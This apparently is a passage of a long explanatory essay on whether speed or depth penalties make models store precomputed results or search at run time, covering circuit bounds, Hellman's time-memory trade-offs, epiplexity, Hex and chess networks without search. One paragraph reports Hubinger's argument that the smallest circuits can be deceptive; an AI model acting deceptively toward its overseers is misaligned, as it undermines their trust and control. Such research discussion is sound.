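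A depth penalty is only slightly higher for storing a million random answers than for a modest calculation, and it is far lower than for any calculation with a thousand steps that must happen in order. This supports Hubinger's claim that a strong enough depth penalty produces a lookup table.

A commenter objected that some functions need less circuit depth than any lookup table. For example, a circuit can report whether a number is odd by connecting the last input bit to the output, with no gates, while a general-purpose lookup still needs depth of order log N. Hubinger replied that he was assuming the intended function is deeper than such a lookup, which he considered a mild assumption for any realistic task.

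The commenter's reply suggests the assumption is less mild than it seemed. A brain or other realistic agent that runs for t steps receives about t bits of data from its senses. A table with an entry for every possible sequence of t bits has 2ᵗ entries, so its depth is about t, which is no better than processing the data step by step. A complete table is much shallower than the calculation it replaces only when that calculation takes many more serial steps than the input has bits. A table that covers only the inputs seen in training can have far fewer entries, but a lookup may still require examining many input bits to tell those inputs apart.

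### When the smallest circuit should store instead of search

Search matters most for the arguments about AI safety. A program that searches examines many candidates before returning one, and a circuit might avoid that work by storing the results. Abram Demski, a researcher in AI alignment, initially thought that a smallest circuit would never search and would instead contain something closer to the memorized output of a search, compressed using abstractions. Another participant in the discussion replied that a circuit can reproduce t steps of a Turing machine with about t² gates, which is often far fewer than a table of stored results needs. Demski concluded that the smallest circuit would start to memorize only where search takes time exponential in the length of the input.

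The t² figure comes from laying out the computation as a grid, with one row for each step and one column for each tape cell. A Turing machine can touch at most about t cells in t steps, so the grid has about t² squares. Beame explains that a fixed number of gates per square is enough to compute each row from the one before. *oblivious turing machines and a crock* (2009), a blog post on the history of these results, credits John Savage with a bound of this kind in 1972.

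Most of those gates do nothing useful, because only the cells near the machine's read/write head can change at any step. But the head's position depends on the input, so the circuit needs gates everywhere the head could be. Pippenger and Fischer (1979), in *Relations Among Complexity Measures*, avoid this by using an oblivious machine, whose head follows the same path whatever the input is. Making a machine oblivious slows it down by a factor of about log t. The circuit then needs gates only along the known path, and wires carry everything else forward. Its size is of order t log t, and its depth is of order t.

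Setting each of these sizes equal to 2ⁿ/n gives the length of search at which a table becomes as small as the simulation, ignoring constant factors:

| Input bits | Gates in a table | Break-even search, t² gates | Break-even search, t log t gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 52,000 | 230 steps | 4,300 steps |
| 40 | 27 billion | 166,000 steps | 920 million steps |
| 60 | 1.9 × 10¹⁶ | 139 million steps | 4 × 10¹⁴ steps |

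Demski's conclusion holds for both simulations, but the tighter one allows much longer searches. The threshold is near 2^(n/2) steps under t² and not far below 2ⁿ under t log t. For example, a program might solve a problem described in 60 bits by trying all settings of 30 switches, which takes about a billion steps at one step per setting. The t² circuit would be larger than a table, while the t log t circuit would be about 600,000 times smaller than a table.

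Constant factors matter a lot for short inputs. If each square of the grid takes 100 gates, the t² threshold for 20 bits falls from 230 steps to 23. The comparison also covers only two designs, and the smallest circuit may be neither. The patterns that let a short program find the answers may let a circuit smaller than either design produce them without checking candidates one by one, so ruling out a table because of its size doesn't prove that the smallest circuit searches.

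### Hard-coding good policies or learning them

Hubinger had argued that the smallest circuits can be deceptive. His argument assumed that, for some collections of tasks, the smallest circuit would learn a policy (a rule for choosing actions) each time it ran. In 2019, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, disagreed and found this assumption strange. He reasoned that people use machine learning because they don't know how to write a good policy directly, but if the policy exists, a circuit that already contains it does not need to learn it. Shah thought that if a penalty on computation removes unnecessary work such as deception, it should also remove the learning and leave only the learned policy.

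Shah suggested handling several tasks with a series of tests to identify the task, followed by the best policy for it. In a predictable environment, the stored part can be even smaller because it needs only the best sequence of actions. Chance events might make a complete table exponentially larger, but a circuit could instead store responses to broader categories of situations.

Hubinger replied that the smallest circuit is different from the fastest program. A circuit's size reflects its width as well as its depth, so a giant table would not be the smallest circuit. Shah countered with a Turing machine that reads the description of a circuit and simulates its gates one at a time, so that running time is proportional to circuit size. He later withdrew this point because running time on one specially built machine is weak evidence about running time on ordinary ones.

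Hubinger's other argument was about the number of tasks. He accepted that the smallest circuit would probably be a lookup table when there are few tasks. But each added task makes the table larger, while a learning algorithm stays about the same size, so with enough tasks the table must become the larger circuit. If a stored policy takes 1,000 gates and a learner takes ten million, storing policies gives the smaller circuit up to about 10,000 tasks. The learner is so large because a circuit needs separate gates for every step of the learning. The number of tasks can easily exceed 10,000 if the input includes training data for the task, because even 40 bits of data can distinguish a trillion tasks.

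Learning at run time gives the smaller circuit when the tasks are both numerous and so varied that no compact set of rules covers them. Hubinger's example was finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex function, a bowl-shaped curve or surface. He expected that something like gradient descent, which repeatedly moves downhill, would be hard to beat on a large enough set. But if all the functions have the form x² + bx + c, the lowest point is at x = −b/2, so one short formula handles infinitely many tasks without search. Shah agreed that a table couldn't cover an unlimited set of inputs, but expected a combination of very good rules of thumb to do best.

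Work on neural networks gives some support to both sides, although ordinary training doesn't select for the smallest circuit. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that the usual case for search depends on search having a short description, and that this case is much weaker when a model has a fixed amount of computation and little pressure to be short. Training can still produce a network that plans. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues study one in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, as a test case for the worry about learned optimizers. The network's existence doesn't show that planning was the smallest solution to its task.

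### Charging for wires and space

Circuit size and depth both ignore the length of wires, so a gate can take its input from anywhere in the circuit without delay. This is unrealistic for a table with billions of entries. The commenter who objected to Hubinger's claim about depth proposed a "realizable-speed" prior instead. The designer chooses a model of physics, and the most probable algorithm is the one that gives its answer soonest in that physics. In the simplest version, gates and wires sit in three-dimensional space and may not overlap. A gate takes one unit of time and space, and a wire takes time and space in proportion to its length.

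A signal that travels for time t can reach a volume of order t³, so a lookup in a table with N entries takes time of order N^(1/3). Heat may increase this to N^(1/2), because if the heat from the gates has to escape through the surface of the device, the number of gates within a given radius grows only with the square of the radius. For a table of 1,048,576 entries, a lookup has a depth of 20 selections but takes about 100 units of time, or about 1,000 with the heat limit.

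Fixed positions also make the table larger. With free wires, a gate can encode about n bits because its inputs can come from any of very many places. On a grid, each cell holds one of a few possible parts and connects only to its neighbors, so it can encode only a fixed number of bits. *The complexity of multilayer d-dimensional circuits* (2021) reports a proof by Kravtsov that the hardest functions need a number of cells of order 2ⁿ on a rectangular grid, and extends such bounds to circuits in two or more dimensions. For 20 input bits, that is about a million cells instead of 52,000 gates, again ignoring constants.

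Hubinger thought the proposal was basically a penalty on circuit size. The commenter said that a penalty on size alone would favor a circuit ten times as deep if it saved a single gate, while a physical penalty would usually favor adding the gate to get the answer sooner. The physical penalty would also tend to favor two simple circuits over one tangled circuit of nearly the same total size, because the simple ones need shorter wires. The commenter therefore guessed that the physical penalty would be better at producing circuits that break problems into parts, but had not tested this.

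The physical penalty still permits many tables. A table is penalized less than a compact calculation that takes a million units of time if it has fewer than about 10¹⁸ entries, or 10¹² with the heat limit. These sizes correspond to inputs of about 60 and 40 bits. Under a pure depth penalty, a table would be penalized less than the same calculation even for inputs of nearly a million bits.

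## How much running time stored results can replace

Most of the tables compared so far held every answer, but a much smaller table can still save a lot of work. Cryptographers have studied how much work it can save since 1980, because a code-breaker may have a year to prepare but only a day to find each key.

### Storing the ends of chains

Suppose a function f takes a whole number from 1 to N and returns a number in the same range. Calculating f(x) from x is quick. The task is to find an x for which f(x) equals a given y. In code-breaking, x is a secret key and y is a known message enciphered with that key. Trying every x takes up to N steps and almost no memory. Looking up y in a complete table, which lists an x for each y, takes one step, but the table has N entries.

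Hellman (1980), in *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off*, found a method between these extremes. Preparation starts from a random number and applies f over and over, which gives a chain such as

17 → 4 → 52 → 38 → 91

The code-breaker stores only the two ends of the chain, 17 and 91. To find the x for which f(x) = 52, the code-breaker applies f to 52, which gives 38, and then to 38, which gives 91, a stored end. The code-breaker then goes back to the start of that chain, 17, and applies f repeatedly until 52 comes up. The number before it is 4, so x is 4. One stored pair replaces four table entries, but each lookup now takes several applications of f.

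Longer chains save more memory only up to a point, because two chains that reach the same number are identical from there on, and the second mostly repeats what the first covers. With m chains of t steps each, such merging becomes common once m × t² is about N. At that size a table covers only about 1/t of the numbers, so Hellman builds t tables, each using a slightly different version of f, for example one that rearranges the output bits. Chains in different tables can then cross without merging. The method stores N/t pairs in total and takes about t² steps to search all the tables. If t is N^(1/3), memory and time are both about N^(2/3). Preparation takes about N steps, as many as one exhaustive search.

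For a million numbers, that means 100 tables of 100 chains, each 100 steps long. The tables hold 10,000 pairs, and a search takes about 10,000 steps. Because some chains merge, each table covers about 0.8% of the numbers instead of 1%, and all 100 together cover about 55%. Adding more tables increases the coverage. In a small trial with 1,024 keys, Hellman covered 81.3% of them with 20 tables of ten chains. A search can also produce false alarms, where the walk from y merges into a stored chain that doesn't contain y, but these increase the expected work by at most half.

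Hellman also designed a machine for breaking the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher with 2⁵⁶ keys. It would cost about $4 million and need roughly a year of preparation. After that, it would find 100 keys a day at about $10 each, compared with $5,000 each by exhaustive search. A penalty on running time would apply to the daily searches but not to the year of preparation.

This kind of partial storage can be the best choice over a wide range of fixed penalties per step. In the example with a million numbers, each stored pair takes 40 bits, so the tables take 400,000 bits, while a complete table takes 20 million. Ignoring the numbers that the chains miss, the chains have the lowest total of storage and step penalties when the penalty per step is between about 0.4 and 2,000 bits. Exhaustive search has the lowest total below that range, and the complete table has the lowest above it. Under Kt,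 the chains would never be worth storing, since making a search 100 times faster saves less than seven bits.

Password crackers use a variant called rainbow tables. Websites defend against them by adding random characters to each password before scrambling it, which creates too many possible inputs to compute results for in advance.

### How small the table can get

The analysis above assumes that f behaves like a random function. If many inputs share the same output, chains merge much sooner. Amos Fiat and Moni Naor extended the method to arbitrary functions in 1991, at the price of more time for the same memory. With M for memory and T for time, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the two results are

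T × M² = N² for a random function

T × M³ = N³ for any function

*Function Inversion Reporting* (Dinur, Golovnev and colleagues, 2026) also gives a more general version of Fiat and Naor's result, T × M² = N³ × q, where q is the probability that two randomly chosen inputs have the same output. For a random function, q is about 1/N, which gives the first formula again.

Andrew Yao proved in 1990 that the table size M times the number of steps T must be at least about N, the size of the full table. Memory can therefore replace time at best in proportion, so a table a tenth of the full size needs at least about ten steps. The known methods need many more steps than this minimum.

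| Share of the full table stored | Steps, random function | Steps, any function | Yao's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 1/100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 1/1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 |

The gap matters in practice. In *The Function-Inversion Problem*, Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan (2019) calculate it for AES-128, a widely used cipher. The best known attack with preparation needs about 2⁸⁶ units each of memory and time, while a method that matched Yao's bound would need 2⁶⁴ of each, about four million times less. Nobody knows whether such a method exists. Proving that it doesn't looks hard, because Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan show that any improvement on Yao's bound would also prove new lower bounds on circuits.

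Permutations, which never give the same output for two inputs, can reach the bound. In the simplest case, the permutation runs through all N numbers in one long cycle. The code-breaker marks every √N-th number on the cycle and stores each marked number with the marked number before it. To invert y, the code-breaker walks forward from y to the next mark, jumps back to the previous mark and walks forward again until reaching y. For a million numbers, this takes 1,000 marks and about 1,000 steps, instead of 10,000 of each.

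Kuszmaul and Kuszmaul (2026), in *Dynamic and Optimal Function Inversion in the Small-Time Regime*, were the first to match Yao's bound for functions in general, but only for tables smaller than the full one by a factor of up to about log N / log log N. Ignoring constants, that factor is seven or eight when N is a trillion. Within that range, time rises only in proportion to the saving in memory. Their method can also update the table quickly when a value of f changes. With memory well below √N, no known method does substantially better than exhaustive search. *Revisiting Time-Space Tradeoffs for Function Inversion* (2023) improved on Fiat and Naor for memory below N^(3/4), according to *Improved Time-Space Tradeoffs for 3SUM-Indexing* (2025).

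Dinur and colleagues improved a related trade-off between table size and running time, for tasks that need every input x that gives an output y. If the table is a tenth of the full size and 100 inputs match, the older method takes about 101,000 steps and the new one about 11,000. The result speeds up several kinds of database search, such as finding all pairs in a stored list of numbers that sum to a given total.

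All of these methods treat f as a black box. They can calculate f(x) for any x they choose but can't use anything about how f works. For example, a function that adds 1 to its input can be inverted without a table by subtracting 1, but these methods can't use that fact. The theorems therefore describe how much storage alone can help when a problem has no other pattern to exploit. If there is such a pattern, a learned model may do better by finding it.

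It also matters whether a penalty counts total steps or serial steps. The steps along a chain must happen in order, but the tables can be searched at the same time. In the example with a million numbers, a search takes about 10,000 steps in total but only about 200 in sequence, 100 to walk forward and up to 100 to replay a chain. A penalty on depth would count only those 200. Doing every step at once is much harder. Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan observed that every useful method known in 2019 chose its next calculation based on earlier ones. *Revisiting Time-Space Tradeoffs for Function Inversion* has since given a method that evaluates f at all its chosen points at once, with memory and time that together still grow more slowly than N. It also proves that no method that guesses a batch of candidates and checks them all at once can do better.

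### Help that depends only on the length of the input

Complexity theorists also ask how much stored information could help with a whole class of problems, not just with inverting one function, no matter how hard that information was to find. They call this information advice. It may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself, so all 32-bit inputs share the same advice.

Testing for primes is a good example. The Miller–Rabin test does a quick calculation on a number using a chosen base. Primes pass with every base, but an occasional composite number passes too. No composite number of up to 32 bits passes with all three of the bases 2, 7 and 61, so storing those three numbers makes the test exact for more than four billion inputs.

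Polynomial-time programs given advice of polynomial length, such as n² or n³ bits for an input of n bits, can compute exactly what circuits with a polynomial number of gates can compute. Notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain how a circuit can imitate such a program, with the advice wired into it. Conversely, a program can simulate a circuit if the advice is a description of that circuit.

NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a program can check in polynomial time. One example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some setting of true-or-false variables meets a list of constraints. Advice of exponential length makes any NP problem easy, because it can be a complete table of answers. By the Karp–Lipton theorem, from *Turing machines that take advice* (Lipton and Karp, 1982), the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level if advice of polynomial length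 were enough to solve satisfiability in polynomial time.

The polynomial hierarchy sorts questions by how often they alternate between "there is" and "for every". An NP question asks whether there is an x that passes a quick test. A second-level question might ask whether there is an opening move such that, for every reply, the position passes a quick test. Each further level adds another alternation. Most complexity theorists expect every level to contain questions that the levels below do not, though nobody has proved it. If the hierarchy collapsed to the second level, every question with more alternations could be restated as a second-level question.

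The proof starts with a question of the form "for every y, is there a z that passes the test?" If small circuits can solve satisfiability, they can also find solutions, by fixing one variable at a time and checking whether a solution remains. The question is then equivalent to "is there a small circuit that, for every y, outputs a z that passes the test?" The circuit doesn't have to be trusted, because the test checks each output. This rewording moves "there is" in front of "for every". If we can always swap the two phrases this way, we can reduce any longer alternation of them to two.

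This result concerns the hardest inputs of each length as the length grows. It does not rule out a table for 20-bit inputs, advice that makes typical cases easy, or advice that cuts an exponential search to a smaller exponential one, as the stored chains do.

Knowledge compilation applies the same idea to reasoning from a fixed set of facts. The facts are available before the questions, so a program can spend a long time rewriting them into a form that makes questions quick to answer. Whether this helps depends on the kind of question. Suppose the facts concern 100 true-or-false variables, and each question asks whether the facts force a particular variable to have a particular value. There are only 200 such questions, so the program can answer them all beforehand and store the answers in 200 bits.

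Now suppose a question can instead ask whether the facts imply that at least one of several variables is false. A single set of facts can then encode every satisfiability problem in which each constraint involves three variables. For 100 variables, there are about 1.3 million possible constraints. Each gets an extra variable that acts as a switch, and the facts state only that if a switch is on, its constraint holds. A list of constraints has no solution exactly when the facts imply that at least one of its switches is off. Any compact rewriting of the facts that let such questions be answered quickly would serve as advice for satisfiability, so the Karp–Lipton theorem makes it very unlikely that one exists.

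### Short descriptions with long computations behind them

Advice may contain information that no short program can produce. In most of the earlier examples, though, a short program already determined the stored results, so storing them saved only time. In 1988 Bennett introduced a measure of this time called logical depth, which is the number of steps that the shortest program for an object, or one nearly as short, takes to print it.

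For the system with 1,000 states and a 200-bit rule, a program of little more than 200 bits can print the 10,000-bit table of final states by simulating each starting state in turn, which takes a billion steps. A program that uses composition is about 100 bits longer but takes only about 26,000 steps. If these are the fastest programs of their lengths, the table's depth is a billion steps when only programs of nearly the shortest length are allowed, but about 26,000 when another 100 bits are allowed. Neither a list of coin flips nor a string of zeros is deep, because the shortest program for the flips just copies them out, and a short program can print the zeros quickly.

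Bennett's slow growth law states that a fast process with a short description cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, except with a small probability. Otherwise, one could print the shallow object, run the process on it and so produce the deep object quickly with a program only slightly longer. (For the law to hold exactly, Bennett's definition requires that the program itself be hard to compress, instead of comparing it with the shortest program for the object.)

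The law implies that if a model contains a deep table, either its training did a long computation or its training data already contained the results of one. But depth measures the least computation needed to produce the table, which may be far less than the computation the table replaces. That is the case here, because the table can be built by composition.

### Models that are longer because time is short

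Logical depth asks how long a nearly shortest program must run. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, reverse the question: they fix a time limit and ask how long the best model is. A model here is a program that can produce random samples of the data and can also calculate the probability of any given string, in both cases within T steps. For data X, the time-bounded description length is

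MDL_T(X) = the smallest value of |P| + E[log 1/P(X)] over all such programs P

Here |P| is the program's length in bits, and E[log 1/P(X)] is the average number of bits needed to specify the data once the program is known. The program with the smallest total then defines two quantities:

S_T(X), the epiplexity, is the length of that program.

H_T(X), the time-bounded entropy, is the average number of bits still needed to specify the data.

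Epiplexity is meant to measure the structure that a model can learn within the time limit, and entropy is meant to measure what remains unpredictable. A million coin flips have an entropy of a million bits and almost no epiplexity. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, the same is nearly true of a million bits that a good pseudorandom generator produces from a seed of a few hundred bits. Their Kt cost is low because a short, fast program produced them, but no polynomial-time model can predict them without the seed. With unlimited time, a model could try every seed.

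Allowing more time can never increase the total, because any program that finishes within a short time limit also finishes within a longer one. But it can change how the total divides, including by making the best model shorter. Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, in which every cell of a grid is alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. A program that predicts the grid's next state only has to apply this rule, so it is very short.

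A model can predict a distant state by applying the same rule again and again if it has enough time. Otherwise, it has to use patterns that emerge from the rule, such as the glider, a group of five live cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps. On a 200-by-200 grid, simulating 400 steps takes 16 million cell updates. A model that recognizes a glider with nothing in its path can place it 100 squares further along the diagonal after one small calculation. But the model has to contain descriptions of gliders, blocks, oscillators and what happens when they collide, so it is much longer than the rule.

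The formal definition of emergence compares two time limits, one growing faster than the other. A process is emergent if the difference in epiplexity between the two limits stays bounded for one step but grows without bound for many steps. Finzi and colleagues have not proved that the Game of Life meets the definition. They expect a larger grid to make more kinds of pattern worth storing, but a small change to the rule can destroy the patterns, which makes a proof difficult.

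### Experiments with cellular automata

The experiments used elementary cellular automata, which are simpler than the Game of Life. Each has a single row of cells, and a cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbors. A rule specifies the next state for each of the eight combinations, so there are 256 possible rules.

The networks were transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Finzi and colleagues estimate the length of a trained network by describing its training run rather than counting its weights. A student network trains on samples from a teacher network, and the estimate is the total number of bits needed to specify those samples to someone who already has the student's predictions. Their time limit therefore has to cover the student's training as well as its use, unlike a penalty on running time.

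In one experiment, networks of one to nine layers were given a row of 64 cells from a cellular automaton and trained to predict the row 48 steps later. The evaluation set contained 100 million cells to predict. Under rule 15, which is periodic, the networks soon predicted almost perfectly and needed to learn little structure. Under rule 30, which looks random, they made no progress, so entropy was at its maximum and epiplexity, the amount of structure learned, stayed low. Under rule 54, which produces patterns that travel and collide, the loss kept falling slowly as the networks learned more structure.

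The three rules have equally short descriptions and take the same time to simulate, so neither description length nor simulation time predicts whether stored patterns can replace simulation. For rule 30, a network without enough time to simulate had nothing useful to store except an impossibly large table.

The experiment on emergence ran the cellular automaton rule 54 for 64 steps. Some networks predicted the final row directly, and others first wrote out 1, 3, 7 or 15 intermediate rows. Networks had up to 32 layers, and the extra rows counted towards both computation and description length. With a small compute budget, direct prediction gave the lowest total description length, and its epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Past a certain budget, the networks that wrote 15 intermediate rows suddenly did better, and both the total and the epiplexity dropped sharply. The networks that wrote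 1, 3 or 7 rows never beat direct prediction.

Finzi and colleagues interpret the drop as a switch from a growing collection of pattern rules to plain simulation. The number of possible cases makes this plausible. With 15 intermediate rows, each prediction covers only four steps, so a cell's new state depends on nine cells, which gives 512 cases. With seven intermediate rows, it depends on 17 cells, which gives 131,072 cases. Over all 64 steps, it can depend on the entire row.

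The evidence for the switch is indirect because it comes from measured description lengths, not from examining what the networks computed. The networks that wrote intermediate rows also trained on those rows, which the direct networks never saw, so compute was not the only difference between them. Finzi and colleagues consider the sharp drop unusual. For natural data such as text, they expect more compute to lead to longer models, since simulating whatever produced the data would take far more compute than is available.

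Another experiment resembles function inversion. Networks had to predict the result of four steps of rule 30 on 32 cells, with up to five of the starting cells hidden. The rule is enough to produce this data, but predicting it well requires working out the hidden cells from the part of the result already revealed. The networks learned to do this as well as possible, but the compute they needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if they were checking every possibility. Epiplexity also rose, so the best model was again longer than the process that generated the data.

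### Structure that may not transfer

A longer model of this kind can predict grids that never appeared in training, because it stores general facts, such as how gliders move, rather than a table of answers. But these facts cover only the patterns and collisions that training included, so the model can fail when a grid contains an unfamiliar object. The short rule gives the right answer for any starting grid.

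Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model has learned, whether or not that structure transfers, so a high value does not guarantee better performance on any particular new task. They did find a connection in chess, where they trained networks on records of games with either the moves or the final position first. Putting the position first forces a network to work backwards to the moves, and it gave higher epiplexity. After further training on 50,000 examples, the two groups solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the networks trained with the position first were clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

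Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026), in *Compositional Objectives*, studied an approximation to epiplexity that takes little compute and can serve as a training objective. They constructed two representations of the same inputs that receive identical scores. A simple classifier can sort the inputs perfectly with one representation but does no better than chance with the other. The proof applies only to the approximation, not to epiplexity itself, but the approximation is what a designer could actually train on.

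## Training as precomputation

Training a neural network resembles the code-breaker's year of preparation. A developer runs one long computation that stores its results in the weights, and the model uses them for every later answer. The results may be facts, rules of thumb or a search procedure, and are rarely just a list of answers. The mix determines how much computation remains at run time.

### Dividing a budget between training and run time

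Hubinger and colleagues describe this choice with a small model, in which the budget is optimization measured in bits. One bit halves the set of policies still under consideration, so 30 bits narrow a billion candidates down to about one. Training supplies P bits in total. The environment contains N different task instances, each of which needs its own policy. The trained model can supply another x bits by searching when it meets an instance, but training must first spend f(x) bits to build a model that can do so. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning the model's responses in advance, spread over all N instances. The best choice of x is then

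x* = argmax of (P − f(x))/N + x

where argmax means the value of x that makes the expression largest. The search at run time isn't divided by N, because the model only has to deal with the instance in front of it.

The paper does not specify f(x). If, for example, f(x) = x² and P = 10,000, the expression is largest at x = N/2, up to a cap of x = 100, where building the ability to search uses the whole training budget.

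| Task instances, N | Bits from search, x* | Bits per instance from tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 |

With ten instances, training does nearly all the computation in advance, but with 200 or more, it is best to use training to build a searcher and do the rest of the computation at run time.

A run-time penalty of λx lowers the best x to N(1 − λ)/2. With λ = 0.5 and 100 instances, it falls from 50 to 25, and it doesn't reach the cap until N = 400. If λ is 1 or more, the model shouldn't search at all. A penalty proportional to x suits a search that halves the candidates at every step, like finding a word in a dictionary. A blind search has to test about 2ˣ candidates to supply x bits, so a penalty per candidate lowers the best x much more. With 200 instances, a penalty of a millionth of a bit per candidate lowers it from 100 to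 about 20.

This reasoning underlies the hypothesis that a penalty on running time favors stored heuristics over search. Within the model, a penalty that grows with x can't raise x*, whatever f is. But the size of the effect depends on assumptions that Hubinger and colleagues call questionable. They assume that every instance needs a completely distinct policy, but in chess a single rule about protecting the queen helps in millions of positions, so training doesn't have to produce it separately for each one. They also admit that N is vague, since an instance of chess could be a position, an opening or the whole game. Finally, they assume that an ability to search takes the same amount of optimization to build in every environment, and that a bit of optimization from training is worth exactly as much as a bit from search.

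### Hex

The first good measurement of the trade-off came from Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, a method that learns by playing against itself. An AlphaZero network guides a search through possible continuations, and Jones varied the number of positions, or nodes, searched before each move from 1 to 512.

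On a nine-by-nine board, each tenfold increase in training compute let a player search about one-fifteenth as many nodes and play equally well. A player that needed 225 nodes per move could therefore do as well with one node after a hundred times as much training. More training can't reduce the search further, because one node is the minimum.

Jones had expected that improving play would take much less computation at run time than in training, and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. His explanation was that a search at run time has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to cover all of them. This difference corresponds to the division by N in the toy model. But in the toy model, replacing one bit of search always takes N bits of training, while in Hex each further reduction in search takes ten times as much training as the last.

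Whether the extra training saves computation overall depends on how many moves the player makes. If the original training used as much computation as a billion moves, ten times as much training uses another nine billion moves' worth. The longer training saves fourteen-fifteenths of the computation on each move, so it reduces total computation after about 9.6 billion moves. As with the multiplication grid, a penalty on running time would favor the longer training from the first move.

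Later work supports part of this picture. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros found that playing strength grows with training compute in a similar way in Connect Four and Pentago. For language models, *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) combines a formula for the benefit of training with one for the benefit of attempting a question several times. When the compute for those attempts is included, it recommends small models trained for far longer than would otherwise be worthwhile. The extra training reduces the compute needed for each attempt, and the developer uses the compute saved to make more attempts.

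### Chess without search

Chess is a harder test than Hex on a small board. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought an ordinary network would plausibly have to learn something like an internal tree search to play chess well.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to store the results of a chess engine's searches in a neural network. They took ten million games from Lichess and had the engine, Stockfish 16, spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations and took 8,864 days of engine time. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the evaluations. To choose a move, the transformer scores each legal move in a single forward pass and plays the one with the highest score, without examining the opponent's replies.

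In fast games on Lichess, the network reached an Elo rating of 2895 against humans. (A player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent should score about 91% of the points.) Against other programs it reached only 2299, while Stockfish with the same 50 milliseconds per move reached 2713. The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, and Stockfish solved 99.8%.

The network can't be a table of positions, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data. It is also too small to be one. Storing the evaluations at seven bits each would take 107 billion bits, but its 270 million 32-bit parameters take up only 8.6 billion. Storage also doesn't explain all of its skill. Among smaller networks with equal parameter counts, those with two layers solved 55% of puzzles and those with sixteen solved 81%. Four layers did worse than two, but the overall trend suggests that the network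 needs capacity for serial computation as well as for stored knowledge.

Some of the network's failures come from information missing from its training data. Its input is only the current position, so it can't detect when a move risks a draw by repetition. It also plays indecisively when it is winning. The data gave every forced checkmate a value of 100%, whether it took three moves or five, so the network may switch between winning plans without completing any. Ruoss and colleagues addressed this by using Stockfish to choose among the top moves in such positions. Other failures were tactical mistakes, which chess programs may exploit more often than humans do.

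Search still makes a strong network much stronger. In a separate tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran between programs, the network from the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero scored 2292 when it chose moves directly and 2858 with a search of 400 simulations per move. With a gap that large, the version with search should take about 96% of the points. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new network design added more than 100 Elo points to Leela, which still uses search and went on to beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, both with search, but these come from a different pool of players and can't be compared directly with 2895.

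Claims that such networks play at grandmaster level without search need some caution. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer the term "master" because the evidence from games against humans consists of online blitz and a five-game exhibition. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a Leela network without search beat a human rated a little over 2100 by 5–0. Nobody has tested these networks in games with long thinking times.

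*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Miłosz et al., 2025) also identifies a problem with copying a search. Leela's network learns to predict how often a search visited each move. Those counts help guide another search, but without one they are only a rough guide to which move is best. The training games also came from a player that searched, so they contain different positions from those the network reaches by itself.

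Miłosz and colleagues had a Leela chess network play against itself without search and rewarded it for the results. After about two thousand training steps, its accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9% on 100,000 puzzles, and from 77% to 81% on checkmates in four moves. Its playing strength stayed the same or improved slightly. A version trained only on puzzles improved most at solving them but lost about 260 Elo points, so puzzle accuracy is a poor measure of how much of a search engine's strength a network has acquired.

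Some evidence supports the guess that a strong chess network would search internally. Monroe and colleagues cite evidence from Jenner and others that a Leela network plans ahead within its forward pass. Miłosz and colleagues describe another study in which the middle layers often found a winning move that the last layers then replaced with a safer one. Training on search results may therefore remove the visible search while leaving some look-ahead inside the network.

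### Moving reasoning into the weights

A language model can learn a method of reasoning without doing any less computation at run time. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) points out that a model whose weights contain reasoning strategies still generates reasoning tokens for each question. To save those tokens, a developer has to train the model to answer without them.

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, trained models to multiply without writing out the steps. They removed the steps gradually. For 12 × 34, the model first learns to write 48 + 360 and then 408. The researchers then delete the first token of the steps, let the model adjust, delete the next and continue until only the answer remains. Trained this way, GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters, multiplied nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy, about 11 times as fast as a version that wrote out the steps.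 The same model trained only on questions and answers got none right.

There are about 8 × 10¹⁷ pairs of nine-digit numbers, and the training set had 808,000 examples, so the model must have learned a procedure. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) partly works out the procedure used by a two-layer model that multiplies four-digit numbers. The first layer combines pairs of digits and stores their products at earlier positions in the text, and the second retrieves the products needed for each digit of the answer, so the model caches intermediate results while it answers. Ordinary training on the same problems stayed below 1% accuracy, even with twelve layers. Training succeeded once Bai and colleagues added a signal that made the model keep track of a running sum. The model therefore had enough capacity for the procedure, but ordinary training failed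 to find it.

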